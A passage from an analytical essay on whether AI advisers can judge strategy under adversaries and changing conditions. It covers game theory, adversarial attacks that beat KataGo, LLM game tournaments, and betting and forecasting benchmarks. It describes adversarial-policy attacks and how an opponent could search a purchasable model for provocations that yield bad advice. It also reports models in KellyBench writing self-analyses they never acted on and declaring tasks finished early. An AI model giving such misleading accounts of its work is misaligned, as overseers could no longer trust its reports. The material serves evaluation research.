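This problem is worse when incidents are rare. In the example of the 200 files, the true risk of fighting was 35% after waiting and 22.5% after an alert. Even if governments tossed a coin to decide whether to wait or issue an alert, they would need about 400 incidents to have a good chance of detecting this large difference. At one serious incident a year, that would take about four centuries, and the neighbour and its weapons would change during that time.

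Faster computers don't do much to speed up learning from the physical world. Silver and Sutton concede that such learning takes as long as the effects of an action take to appear, and that a new drug still needs long trials. Drug companies can at least give the drug to thousands of patients at once. Human leaders also have to wait for results, which is why they lack the practice that Kahneman and Klein require for trustworthy intuition.

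Simulated crises would give a model as much practice as its developers could afford. But unlike a proof checker, which reliably identifies valid proofs, a simulation of the neighbour is only as accurate as its designers' beliefs about the neighbour. A model that trained on it for a million rounds could become excellent at beating the simulated neighbour, but not necessarily the real one.

Some feedback is still available during the crisis. The private message the adviser recommends is a small test, and the reply may arrive within hours, in time to change the plan. A model that has learned to run small tests and revise its theory could be useful here, perhaps more useful than a general who made up his mind years ago. But unlike a key in a puzzle game, the neighbour's officers will know that the prime minister is testing them, and they may choose their reply to mislead her.

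## Opponents who adapt

If the neighbour's officers work out how the prime minister and her AI adviser reach decisions, they can go beyond sending one misleading reply and look for a provocation that reliably leads to a bad decision. A strategy with an excellent record can still lose badly to an opponent who has studied it.

### How much a player can lose

Exploitability is how much a player loses to the opponent best suited to beat that player's strategy. The definition is simplest for a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player wins exactly what the other loses. Let u(s, t) be a player's average payoff when she uses strategy s and her opponent uses strategy t. The most she can guarantee herself, whatever her opponent does, is the value of the game:

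v = maxₛ minₜ u(s, t)

An opponent who knows her strategy will choose the t that leaves her with least, so

exploitability(s) = v − minₜ u(s, t)

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a man plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A woman who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so she gains 0.1 points per round on average. Always playing rock would gain her nothing, and always playing scissors would lose her 0.1. Paper is therefore her best reply, and his exploitability is 0.1.

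But if he notices and switches to scissors, she loses 1 point every round. Her exploitability is 1, ten times his. She would win about 10 points by playing paper for a hundred rounds, then lose them all in ten rounds against scissors. He might have played too much rock on purpose, to tempt her into playing only paper.

She could instead choose each move a third of the time, at random. He then wins, loses and draws equally often whatever he does, so her exploitability is zero even if he knows her strategy. If both play this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, a situation game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

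Equilibrium play is safe in every two-player zero-sum game for the same reason. When a player uses her equilibrium strategy, her opponent can't do better than play his own. If he does anything else, he gets the same or less, and because the game is zero-sum, she gets the same or more. But she may miss easy gains, as when the equal mix wins her nothing on average against the man who plays too much rock.

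### When equilibrium play stops being safe

With three players, two can combine against the third. Suppose each of three people secretly chooses heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them 1 point. If all three choose at random, each breaks even on average and none can do better by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium. Now suppose two of them secretly agree always to match each other. If the third keeps to the equilibrium strategy of choosing at random, they will differ from the other two half the time and lose 2 points each time, for an average loss of 1 point per round.

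Shared interests cause a different problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each of these is an equilibrium, but the drivers will crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. To choose well, each driver needs to know what the other expects, which can't be calculated from the road.

An equilibrium calculation also requires a list of the possible moves and of each outcome's value to each side, which the prime minister doesn't have. Other governments may join in on either side, she and the neighbour both want to avoid a war, and the neighbour might do something her staff never considered, such as cutting an undersea cable. She can't find a strategy that is guaranteed to be safe, so she has to judge what these particular opponents will do.

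### The attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has two players, fixed rules and a clear winner, so practice seems likely to make a program very hard to exploit. The program KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and became far stronger than any human. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

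The attacker trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could not read KataGo's weights, but it could give the network any position and see the output. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Before training, the attacker would have lost almost every game to the full program, so it started against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

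The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game while KataGo was behind on points, though this worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

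The attacker could beat KataGo but lost even to amateurs, whom KataGo could beat. Human experts also learned the ring trick and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The updated program defended well against the old attacker. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a newly trained attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another new attacker used an unrelated trick that led KataGo to give up two stones without gaining anything in return.

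The researchers then tried two defences of their own. In the first, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat it and it learned to beat the attacker. The final version usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. Searching 4,096 positions cut that attacker's win rate to 4%, though the attacker from the ninth round still won 42% of games when KataGo searched 65,536.

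The other defence replaced the network. KataGo's network combined information from small patches of the board, and its developer suspected that this was why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate any part of the board directly to any other. A new attacker still beat this program in 78% of games, again using a ring.

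Any single attack was easy to stop, but an opponent who could keep training found another. The new rings looked much like the old ones to people, and a novice can learn to defend against them from a short explanation. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular positions without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly to blame, because a program playing an equally strong copy that chooses moves the same way is unlikely to explore a weakness that neither has encountered. Qwen2-7B learned more from equal opponents than from stronger or weaker ones, but such practice may leave gaps in what a model learns.

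Newer networks may be harder to attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network and reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so they tested an old attack rather than one trained against the new network. According to KataGo's training website, the program has learned from more than 106 million games, and in August 2026 it began moving to transformer networks. Nobody seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker.

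KataGo's failure is evidence against the idea that experience would fix a text-trained model's judgment. KataGo has had far more experience of Go than any general has of war, but it lacked experience of opponents who were looking for its particular mistakes. Its failure isn't evidence about the limits of writing, because KataGo did not learn Go from text.

The comparison with people is less clear. KataGo could not learn between games, whereas a human champion who lost two rings would start to watch for them. But nobody can copy a champion and play millions of games against the copy, so nobody knows what a similar search would find in a person. Experienced commanders do have weaknesses that an opponent can find. In 1944 the Allies used double agents and a fictitious army to persuade the German high command that the main invasion would come at Calais, and German divisions stayed there for weeks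 after the landings in Normandy.

### Advice that opponents have read

The attacker could beat KataGo because it could find out in advance what KataGo would do. Publishing a strategy gives opponents a similar advantage. If convoys follow a published army manual and travel at dawn because ambushes are rare then, anyone who reads the manual knows when to lie in wait. In a market, rivals can ruin a published strategy just by copying it, because their buying raises the price of the recommended shares until little profit is left.

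McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 variables that academic studies had found to predict which shares would do better than others. For each one, they compared the returns an investor could have made during the years the original study covered, between those years and publication, and after publication. Compared with the first period, returns were 26% lower in the second and 58% lower in the third.

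Some of the original patterns were probably partly luck, which would explain why returns fell before anyone had read the study. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as the most that luck could account for, and attribute the further 32 points to investors trading on the published result. This explanation also fits their findings that the most profitable predictors lost most after publication, and that returns were higher among shares that are risky or difficult to trade, where exploiting a pattern costs more.

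Returns have since become very small in the shares that large investors can easily trade. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) reports that the median predictor earned about 0.48% a month across all shares up to 2005. After that, it earned about 0.19% across all shares and only 0.07% among larger companies. Investors reading published studies may not have caused the whole decline, because patterns that researchers found by trawling through data, with no published study behind them, also lost about half their returns after the years in which they were found.

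Advice can stop working once opponents learn it, which is a problem for any adviser that learned from published writing, whether a model or a person with an MBA. The advice may have been correct when it was written, and its author's success may be why it no longer works. Only some advice loses value this way. The advice to choose rock, paper and scissors at random and equally often is just as good after everyone has read it, because it doesn't depend on an opponent's mistake. Advice to play paper against people who favor rock works only until they read it. Much strategic writing is of the second kind, because it describes how a particular enemy or market tends to behave.

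### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The game is not zero-sum, but in any single round a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Over many rounds, players can reward cooperation and punish defection. No single strategy is best against every opponent, so a good player has to work out what sort of opponent they face.

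In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) entered language models in a tournament against 240 strategies that researchers have collected since 1980. The main text does not name the models. They matched or beat the best of these strategies, including tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Like other successful strategies, the models tended to cooperate at first, punish defection and forgive. They gained points more slowly against strategies that adjusted to their play. Singh and colleagues take this as a hint that the models had patterns an opponent could exploit.

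The researchers also changed the opponent's strategy in the middle of a game. The models responded within a few rounds, but the paper contradicts itself about whether people adapted faster. Its introduction says they did, while its results table shows the best model adapting in 3.7 rounds on average and the ten human participants in 5.4. The measure is also doubtful because it counts the rounds a player takes to recover from the change. When the opponent switched from cooperating to defecting, the models cooperated less at first and then gradually returned to cooperating, which is a poor response to someone who keeps defecting. With only ten people and two conflicting accounts, the study doesn't establish who adapts better.

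Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran a different series of tournaments in 2025, without human players. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside classic strategies, and gave players that did well more copies in the next phase. They also varied how likely a match was to end after each round, so that a model could not just repeat a textbook answer. The models usually survived, but they played differently. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when most of the other players were hostile, and did badly as a result. Anthropic's model was the quickest to cooperate again after an opponent defected.

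In both studies, most opponents were simple programs. Tit-for-tat, for example, responds to each move but never changes its rule to exploit a weakness it has discovered. These tournaments therefore show that models can recognise an opponent's strategy and respond sensibly, but not that they can cope with an opponent who is studying them.

### The MindGames arena

Opponents were more varied in a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a large annual machine learning conference. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes how 76 teams submitted 944 AI agents to play four games. These included a three-player prisoner's dilemma and Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. People designed the agents but did not play.

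One team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and came first in the unrestricted division for general play, ahead of agents that used the much larger GPT-5 with instructions but no training on the games. This agrees with the evidence from self-play that a model can learn strategic skills from practice that it did not learn from text. But several teams reported that their agents had learned to beat only the opponents they trained against. One team's agents settled on particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and always defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

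The competition also shows that rankings can easily mislead. In Secret Mafia, a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the rest try to identify them through discussion and votes. The top-ranked agent in the division for small models made an invalid move in 4 of its 130 games, while at least one of its opponents made one in 129 of them. Games that ended because of an invalid move lasted fewer than three turns on average, which left little time for deduction. A high rank in this game therefore mostly meant that an agent followed the rules more reliably than its opponents.

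### Poker and Werewolf

Two-player poker allows a more exact test because it is zero-sum and programs can now play it close to equilibrium. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play 5,000 hands each against such a program, which their company sells as a study tool. The models had no calculators or other tools, and no humans took part.

Every model lost. GPT-5.3 lost the least, at 16 big blinds per hundred hands after an adjustment for luck. A big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand. GPT-5.4 lost 18 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20, but these differences are too small to rank the three. An agent that folded every hand would have lost about 65, and GPT-4, released in 2023, lost 136. Some of the models' mistakes were careless. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, for example by treating two cards as the same suit when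 they weren't.

GPT-5.3 was also predictable. When an opponent opened the betting with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its best cards and matched the bet with nearly all the others. An alert opponent would learn to fold whenever GPT-5.3 raised again. Provost and colleagues think all the models they tested are likely to be highly exploitable, but their program couldn't take advantage of this because it doesn't adapt to its opponent. Similarly, in rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will break even on average against a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability. Measuring how much GPT-5.3 could lose would require training an opponent to beat it.

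Results are harder to interpret when there are more players at the table. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), 17 models played 20,000 hands against one another in ten-player games. GPT-5.2 came first, but models with very different styles also did well, and luck mattered so much that a model could win with one seating order and go out early with another.

Google DeepMind and the data-science company Kaggle run a similar platform, Game Arena, where leading models play one another at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a relative of Secret Mafia. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the Werewolf rankings in January 2026. They could, for example, notice that a player's votes didn't match their public claims, and use this to persuade teammates. An adviser that compares a government's statements with its actions needs the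 same skill. But models may lie in ways that other models easily detect, so success at Werewolf against other models doesn't show how they would do against a practised human liar.

### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

The best-known test against people dates from 2022, when Meta entered a program called Cicero in 40 online games of Diplomacy. In this game, seven players representing European powers negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets at the same time. They need allies to make progress, and any ally may break a promise. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than once.

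Cicero combined a language model, which handled the messages, with a separate planning program, which predicted what the other players would do and chose the moves. Its designers kept its play close to that of humans, because a program that practised only against itself might have settled on conventions that people don't share.

The human players tried to win, but they don't seem to have realised that Cicero was a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses peculiar to it. The games were also short and anonymous. Someone who played Cicero a hundred times, knowing it was a program, might have found a trick equivalent to the ring in Go.

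### What an opponent could learn about the adviser

None of these contests included a search for a strategy that beats one particular language model, like the search Wang and colleagues ran against KataGo. MindGames came closest, since teams could revise their agents after seeing their first-stage results, but the teams were trying to beat the whole field. The newest models haven't faced such a search either. GPT-6 Astra did best in the TextCraft tournament, but its opponents had not trained to beat it.

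If the prime minister's adviser runs on a model that anyone can buy, the neighbour's officers could try the search themselves. They could describe the satellite failure to their own copy, ask what it would advise the prime minister to do after each of a thousand possible provocations, and choose the provocation that produces the worst advice. They would not need the model's weights, just as the attacker did not need KataGo's.

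But their copy would not have her private briefing, and the same model may give different advice when it has different information. She could have her own staff run the search first, and distrust any recommendation that changes completely when they alter a minor detail. The general offers some protection because the neighbour can't buy a copy of him. But the neighbour's officers have dealt with him for thirty years, and they may know his habits better than he does.

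## Conditions that change

Even if nobody sets out to mislead the general, his thirty years of experience can go out of date. The officers he knows will retire, the neighbour may buy faster missiles, and a new president may promote commanders for taking risks that the last one punished. Changes like these make a domain non-stationary. Anyone who learned from the past, whether from experience or from reading, has to notice the change and work out how much of the old knowledge still holds.

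### What can change

Let P(y | x, a) be the probability of outcome y if someone takes action a in situation x. Sometimes a situation is unfamiliar to someone, but these probabilities haven't changed. For example, a driver from a hot country might meet an icy road for the first time. Tyres grip ice the same way they always have, so she could have prepared by practising on ice or, to some extent, by reading about it.

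In other cases the probabilities themselves change. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from European football. Teams had long done better at home, but this advantage shrank in 2020, when pandemic rules kept crowds out of stadiums. Anyone who still relied on earlier seasons would have overrated home teams, and studying more of those seasons would not have helped.

A person's own actions can also change the probabilities. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in economic data depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a government that starts to exploit a pattern may destroy it. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

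Suppose that unemployment in some country follows the rule

u = 5 − 0.5 × (π − πᵉ)

where u is the unemployment rate in per cent, π is inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages. Unexpected inflation makes workers cheaper than employers had planned, so employers hire more of them. If everyone has expected 2% inflation for decades, the records will fit u = 6 − 0.5π, and a finance minister who studies them will conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment from 5% to 3%. At first it does. Then workers come to expect 6% inflation and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to 5%. The workers weren't trying to defeat the minister, as an opponent in war would be. They only learned what to expect.

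The prime minister's adviser could make the same mistake. Private messages may have calmed the neighbour because governments seldom sent them. If the adviser recommends one for every incident, the neighbour's officers may start to treat them as routine. A theory of why the messages worked might help the adviser foresee this, but more records from the old period would not. Such theories can be written down, as Lucas's was.

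### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses against fire faces risk, because past fires give a fairly reliable rate. The prime minister faces what economists now call Knightian uncertainty. She has no set of similar cases from which to estimate the chance that a satellite failure will lead to war, and she may not be able to list everything that could happen.

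Milton Friedman rejected the distinction because he thought economists can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability. He was right that anyone can name a number. If the general had to choose between bets on war, his choices would imply a probability. But he might choose differently tomorrow, and he cannot bet on an event he has not thought of. The formula V(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o) also has no term for such an event. The prime minister could add a term for "something else", but she would still have to guess how bad it would be and which of her options made it more likely.

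Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that the mathematics of machine learning leaves this kind of uncertainty out. The standard theory of learning from examples assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training cases. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the world in which a system will act is the one in which it trained. It also commonly maximises a discounted sum of rewards,

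G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a disaster a thousand steps away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of one that happens now. Some researchers train systems on many tasks so that they learn how to learn, but a researcher still chooses the range of tasks.

Lehman and colleagues worry that training a system hard against foreseen dangers can make it more fragile against unforeseen ones, because it comes to depend on its designers' assumptions. They compare this with the 2007 mortgage crisis, when lenders' risk models wrongly assumed that large numbers of risky loans would not fail together.

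They would rather learn from evolution, in which many different organisms arise and the ones that can't cope die out. Zebra mussels reached North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, although nothing had prepared them for those lakes. But most of evolution's variants fail, and the prime minister has only one country to risk. A more useful lesson from the same paper is that some choices hold up better than others even when nobody can give the odds. Airliners carry spare fuel without anyone listing every reason they might need it. A private message offers a little of the same protection, because the prime minister can still put troops on alert afterwards.

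The description of the mathematics is largely correct, but it doesn't settle what a trained model can do. Evolution selected people for surviving and having children, yet people can prove theorems. Lehman and colleagues conceded that language models were probably trained on Knight's work, and certainly on a great deal of human reasoning about unfamiliar situations. They doubted that this would be enough, and pointed to puzzles that language models had until recently been unable to solve. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although those games have fixed rules and allow repeated attempts.

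A model can therefore reason in words about a case its training did not cover. It can write that it has never seen such a case, that its estimate is unreliable, and that it should take a small, reversible step. It may still not take that step, and betting can test whether it does.

### What it costs to miss a change

Suppose a gambler can bet as often as she likes at even odds, so that a winning bet earns as much as she staked, and she wins 55% of the time. If she stakes everything, her first loss will ruin her, and if she stakes pennies, she wastes her advantage. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the share of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run:

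f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

where p is her chance of winning and r is the profit on each pound staked. At even odds r is 1, so she should stake 2 × 0.55 − 1, or 10%.

Each win then multiplies her money by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so her average growth per bet is

g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

which comes to about +0.005, or half a per cent. If her chance of winning falls to 45% and she goes on staking 10%, the formula gives about −0.015. Each bet now costs her three times what it used to gain.

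The loss is larger than the old gain because swings shrink her money even when wins and losses balance. A win followed by a loss leaves her with 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of what she had, a loss of about 0.005 per bet in good times and bad. Her advantage used to add 0.010 per bet, which left her 0.005 ahead, but her disadvantage now takes away another 0.010, so she loses about 0.015 per bet.

Many professionals stake less than Kelly's formula recommends because they know their estimates may be wrong. With a 5% stake, the gambler would keep three-quarters of her growth while she won 55% of her bets, and would lose only about 0.006 per bet after the change.

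### Long and short memories

The gambler can't see her chance of winning, p, so she has to estimate it from her results. If she uses her last n bets, her estimate will typically be wrong by about √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 10 percentage points for 25 bets and 2.5 points for 400. If her true chance of winning is 55%, she will lose more than half of her last 25 bets about 31% of the time, but more than half of her last 400 only about 2% of the time.

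But after her chance falls to 45%, the last 400 bets are still mostly old results. Her estimate will take about 200 bets to fall to 50%. If she keeps staking 10% until then, she will typically lose 95% of her money. Even if she recalculates her stake after every bet, she will lose roughly three-quarters of her money. With a 25-bet memory, her estimate would reach 50% after about a dozen bets, and she would lose about a sixth of her money.

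Relying on more past results makes an estimate less sensitive to luck but slower to reflect a change. Statisticians often compromise by giving each result less weight as it ages, but they still have to choose how fast the weight should fall, and the right rate depends on how often the world changes.

Reading about a change can sometimes help people adapt before they feel its effects, provided they act on what they read. If the gambler reads that the casino has changed its dice, she can throw out her old results before she loses any money. The prime minister's adviser could do the same after reading in a newspaper that the neighbour has replaced its chief of staff.

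### KellyBench: one football season

Grady and colleagues tested whether models could adapt by having them bet on a replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000. On each matchday, it received the bookmakers' odds, placed its bets, and then received the results and new player statistics. It also had match records going back to 1993, and could write and run its own prediction programs. It had to bet every matchday, but could bet as little as a penny.

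Five models each played the season five times. Every model lost money on average. Only 3 of the 25 runs ended in profit, and 6 lost everything. People with experience at professional betting funds helped write a 52-point marking scheme for the quality of each strategy. It gave credit, for example, for staking a fraction of the Kelly bet size.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
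|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for clubs that had just come up from a lower division. Luton Town, for example, had not played in the top division since 1992, so the Premier League records contained none of its matches. On the opening day, a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written gave newly promoted Burnley a 40% chance of beating Manchester City, the champions, while the odds implied 12.5%. Opus followed its program and lost 13% of its money on the match.

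Opus also made one of the best recoveries in the study during that run. It worked out what was wrong with its program, built a new one that stayed closer to the bookmakers' odds, and finished the season almost level.

Runs in which the model kept adapting lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs in which it never adapted. The stronger models adapted more often, so adapting may not explain the whole difference. The most profitable Opus run never changed its method and survived because its bets were small. In another run, GPT-5.4 kept switching to whichever of four betting rules had the best record so far, and ended with the worst result of its five runs. It may have been reacting mostly to luck, which is a risk when choosing a rule from a short record.

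### Stating a method and following it

Many of the models identified the right approach but did not follow it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for calculating a cautious Kelly stake, but never managed to use it when placing bets. In the same run, a garbled command placed about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. During one season, GLM-5 wrote three reports on its own mistakes. It correctly attributed its losses to using a fixed 25% estimate for draws and overrating home teams, but changed neither. In 8 of the 25 runs, the model declared the season finished while matches remained.

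Some of these failures have little to do with judgment. Kimi's bet on Burnley, for example, resulted from trouble with its software tools. GLM-5's reports are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on an adviser's explanations, because a reader would reasonably have concluded from them that it was about to improve. People also fail to follow their own good advice, but the prime minister would be wrong to assume that an adviser that writes well about uncertainty will handle it well.

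Grady and colleagues also gave Opus a research report and more than 30 academic papers on football prediction and betting. Neither Opus's results nor its strategy score improved. It read the report but not all of the papers, and it adopted a well-known method from 1997 that specialists now consider outdated. Moving Opus to a different harness, Claude Code, did not help either.

But when the researchers gave Opus the experts' marking scheme, its strategy score rose to 55% and its average loss fell to 0.7%. Each of these comparisons used only three runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Both the papers and the marking scheme were text, but the papers left Opus to decide which of many methods mattered, while the marking scheme contained the experts' decisions. The TextCraft handbooks showed a similar difference between a definite plan and sensible generalities.

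### How hard the bets were to win

Losing to a bookmaker is weak evidence of bad judgment. The odds in KellyBench included a margin of about 5.3%, so a bettor whose estimates were as good as the bookmaker's would still lose about 5p of every pound staked. The Premier League attracts heavy betting, and its odds are among the hardest to beat. KellyBench also used odds from just before kick-off, when bookmakers may have known about late injuries that the models did not. Grady and colleagues tried only single-agent harnesses, and a team of agents might have done better.

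People found the task hard too. Someone with two years' experience of building football models spent a week preparing a strategy that made 5.1%. They tried about 260 signals and kept fewer than ten, because several had worked for a few seasons and then failed. The strategy placed only 39 bets, and by its own probabilities it had a 38% chance of losing money over the season. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. Both did better than any model's average, but results from two people over one season can't establish that people are better at this. A standard statistical method from the 1990s lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five models.

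The season was also over before the models' training ended, so they may have remembered some results. GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had beaten Burnley 3–0. The researchers told the models to bet only by rule, and they believe the models complied. If the models did use what they remembered, their losses reflect even more poorly on their betting.

A model that could not beat the odds could have bet a penny a day and finished the season with practically all of its money, ahead of every model's average. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage and bet a penny on 60% of matchdays. Recognising when one has no advantage is an important part of judgment in a market, and most of the models either didn't recognise that they had none or didn't act on it.

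### Newer models at the World Cup

Nobody seems to have published KellyBench results for the strongest models of late 2026. The closest tests with later models come from the men's football World Cup in the summer of 2026. The models could not have remembered the match results because the matches had not yet been played.

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI assistants to search the web before each of the 104 matches and bet up to $100 of imaginary money. The betting market's probabilities were slightly more accurate than any assistant's. Grok made 10.3% on the money it staked, GPT-5.5 made 8.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 3.7%, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 18.1%.

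The assistants agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so the differences between them came mainly from how they bet. Opus mentioned the odds in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and those bets lost 24%. Betting on an outsider can be sensible if the odds are long enough, but Opus evidently misjudged the odds or was unlucky.

A gambler who bet $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041, more than any of the assistants, but would also have staked more than any of them. The gambler's return of 10.0% is about the same as Grok's. Favourites won more often than their odds implied, so backing them was profitable in this tournament, and Opus might have done better in another year.

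*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same tournament, giving them web search and detailed notes on every team. The models picked the right result 63.9% of the time on average, while always backing the bookmaker's favourite would have been right 64.4% of the time. A majority vote of the six models was right 65.4% of the time, about one match more than backing the favourite.

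These models avoided the disasters of KellyBench largely by staying close to the market. This is sensible if a good market exists, but the prime minister has no market to consult about what the neighbour's silence means. In eight matches, all four assistants that Ding and colleagues tested were also wrong in the same way, so a government that consulted four models might not get four independent opinions.

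### A market that reacts to the player

Small bets don't change the odds, so neither World Cup test involves the problem Lucas described. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation that does involve it. A model runs an invented football club for 20 simulated years, buying and selling players, negotiating contracts and answering to a board that can fire it. If it offers too little for a player, the selling club secretly raises its price. Repeated dealings with the same club also push prices up.

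None of the 15 models learned the hidden prices, even after hundreds of rejected bids. They needed a median of 30 offers per player signed. Every low offer meant to test a price also raised it, so the models' own bids were part of what made prices hard to find. The rules for raising prices never changed, which should make them easier to learn than a real rival's habits.

The models still managed their clubs well in other ways. All 15 lasted the full 20 years, while simple scripted managers usually failed. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 90.9, close to the 95.5 scored by a program that could see all the hidden information. Six people also played, each for the first time. Four failed before the end, and the best of the six finished level with the weakest models. Practised players might have done much better, but this result gives reason not to assume that people naturally cope with a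 changing market.

Memory was a weakness here too. Each decision began as a new conversation, and the model's plans survived only if it wrote them in a notebook. Some models added to their notes without removing anything, so old plans piled up. Others rewrote the whole plan every season and lost what they had learned. The gambler makes much the same mistakes when its memory is too long or too short.

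### Why trading contests reveal so little

Most live contests with real money are far too short, though they seem to offer the most convincing test of judgment. In October 2025 the company Nof1 started Alpha Arena, in which six language models each traded cryptocurrency futures with $10,000 for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%, while the other four lost roughly 30% to 63%. Grok lost nearly half its money in that round, but an experimental newer version came first in a later round with US shares.

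A simple calculation shows how little such rankings mean. Suppose a trader has real skill that earns 20% a year on average, and her yearly results vary around this with a standard deviation of 40%, which is mild for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Over 17 days her skill adds about 0.9%, while luck typically adds or subtracts about 8.6%. For her average return to stand two standard errors above zero, she would need

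(2 × 40 / 20)² = 16 years

of results. A very large loss in two weeks does show that a model took dangerous risks, since a careful trader could hardly lose 60% in that time. But a gain of 22% could easily be luck. Sixteen years of results would be better evidence of skill, if the market stayed the same for that long.

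## Forecasting as a test of judgment

A trader may need sixteen years of results to show skill, but a forecaster can answer hundreds of questions in a few months. For each question, the forecaster gives the probability of a definite event, such as a government losing a confidence vote by the end of June, and anyone can later check whether it happened. Forecasting therefore provides much more evidence about judgment than a trading contest, although it tests only part of what a strategist has to do.

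### Why the questions are about the future

A model may answer a question about the past from memory. Researchers used to guard against this by asking about events that happened after a model's training data ended. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is unreliable because estimates of when the data ended may be wrong, and later training may add newer facts. KellyBench's models, for example, may have remembered some of the football results they were betting on.

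No document can contain an answer that nobody knows yet, so the model has to apply what it learned from earlier cases to a new one. People can also answer the same question on the same day with the same news. This makes the test fair, though not always hard. For example, a model that forecasts whether a central bank will raise interest rates next month can draw on hundreds of similar decisions.

### Brier scores and calibration

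The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is p, the average score for a forecast f is

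p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p. An analyst who believes that a ceasefire has a 70% chance of holding expects to score 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive. The second term, p(1 − p), comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1% chance, so scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable.

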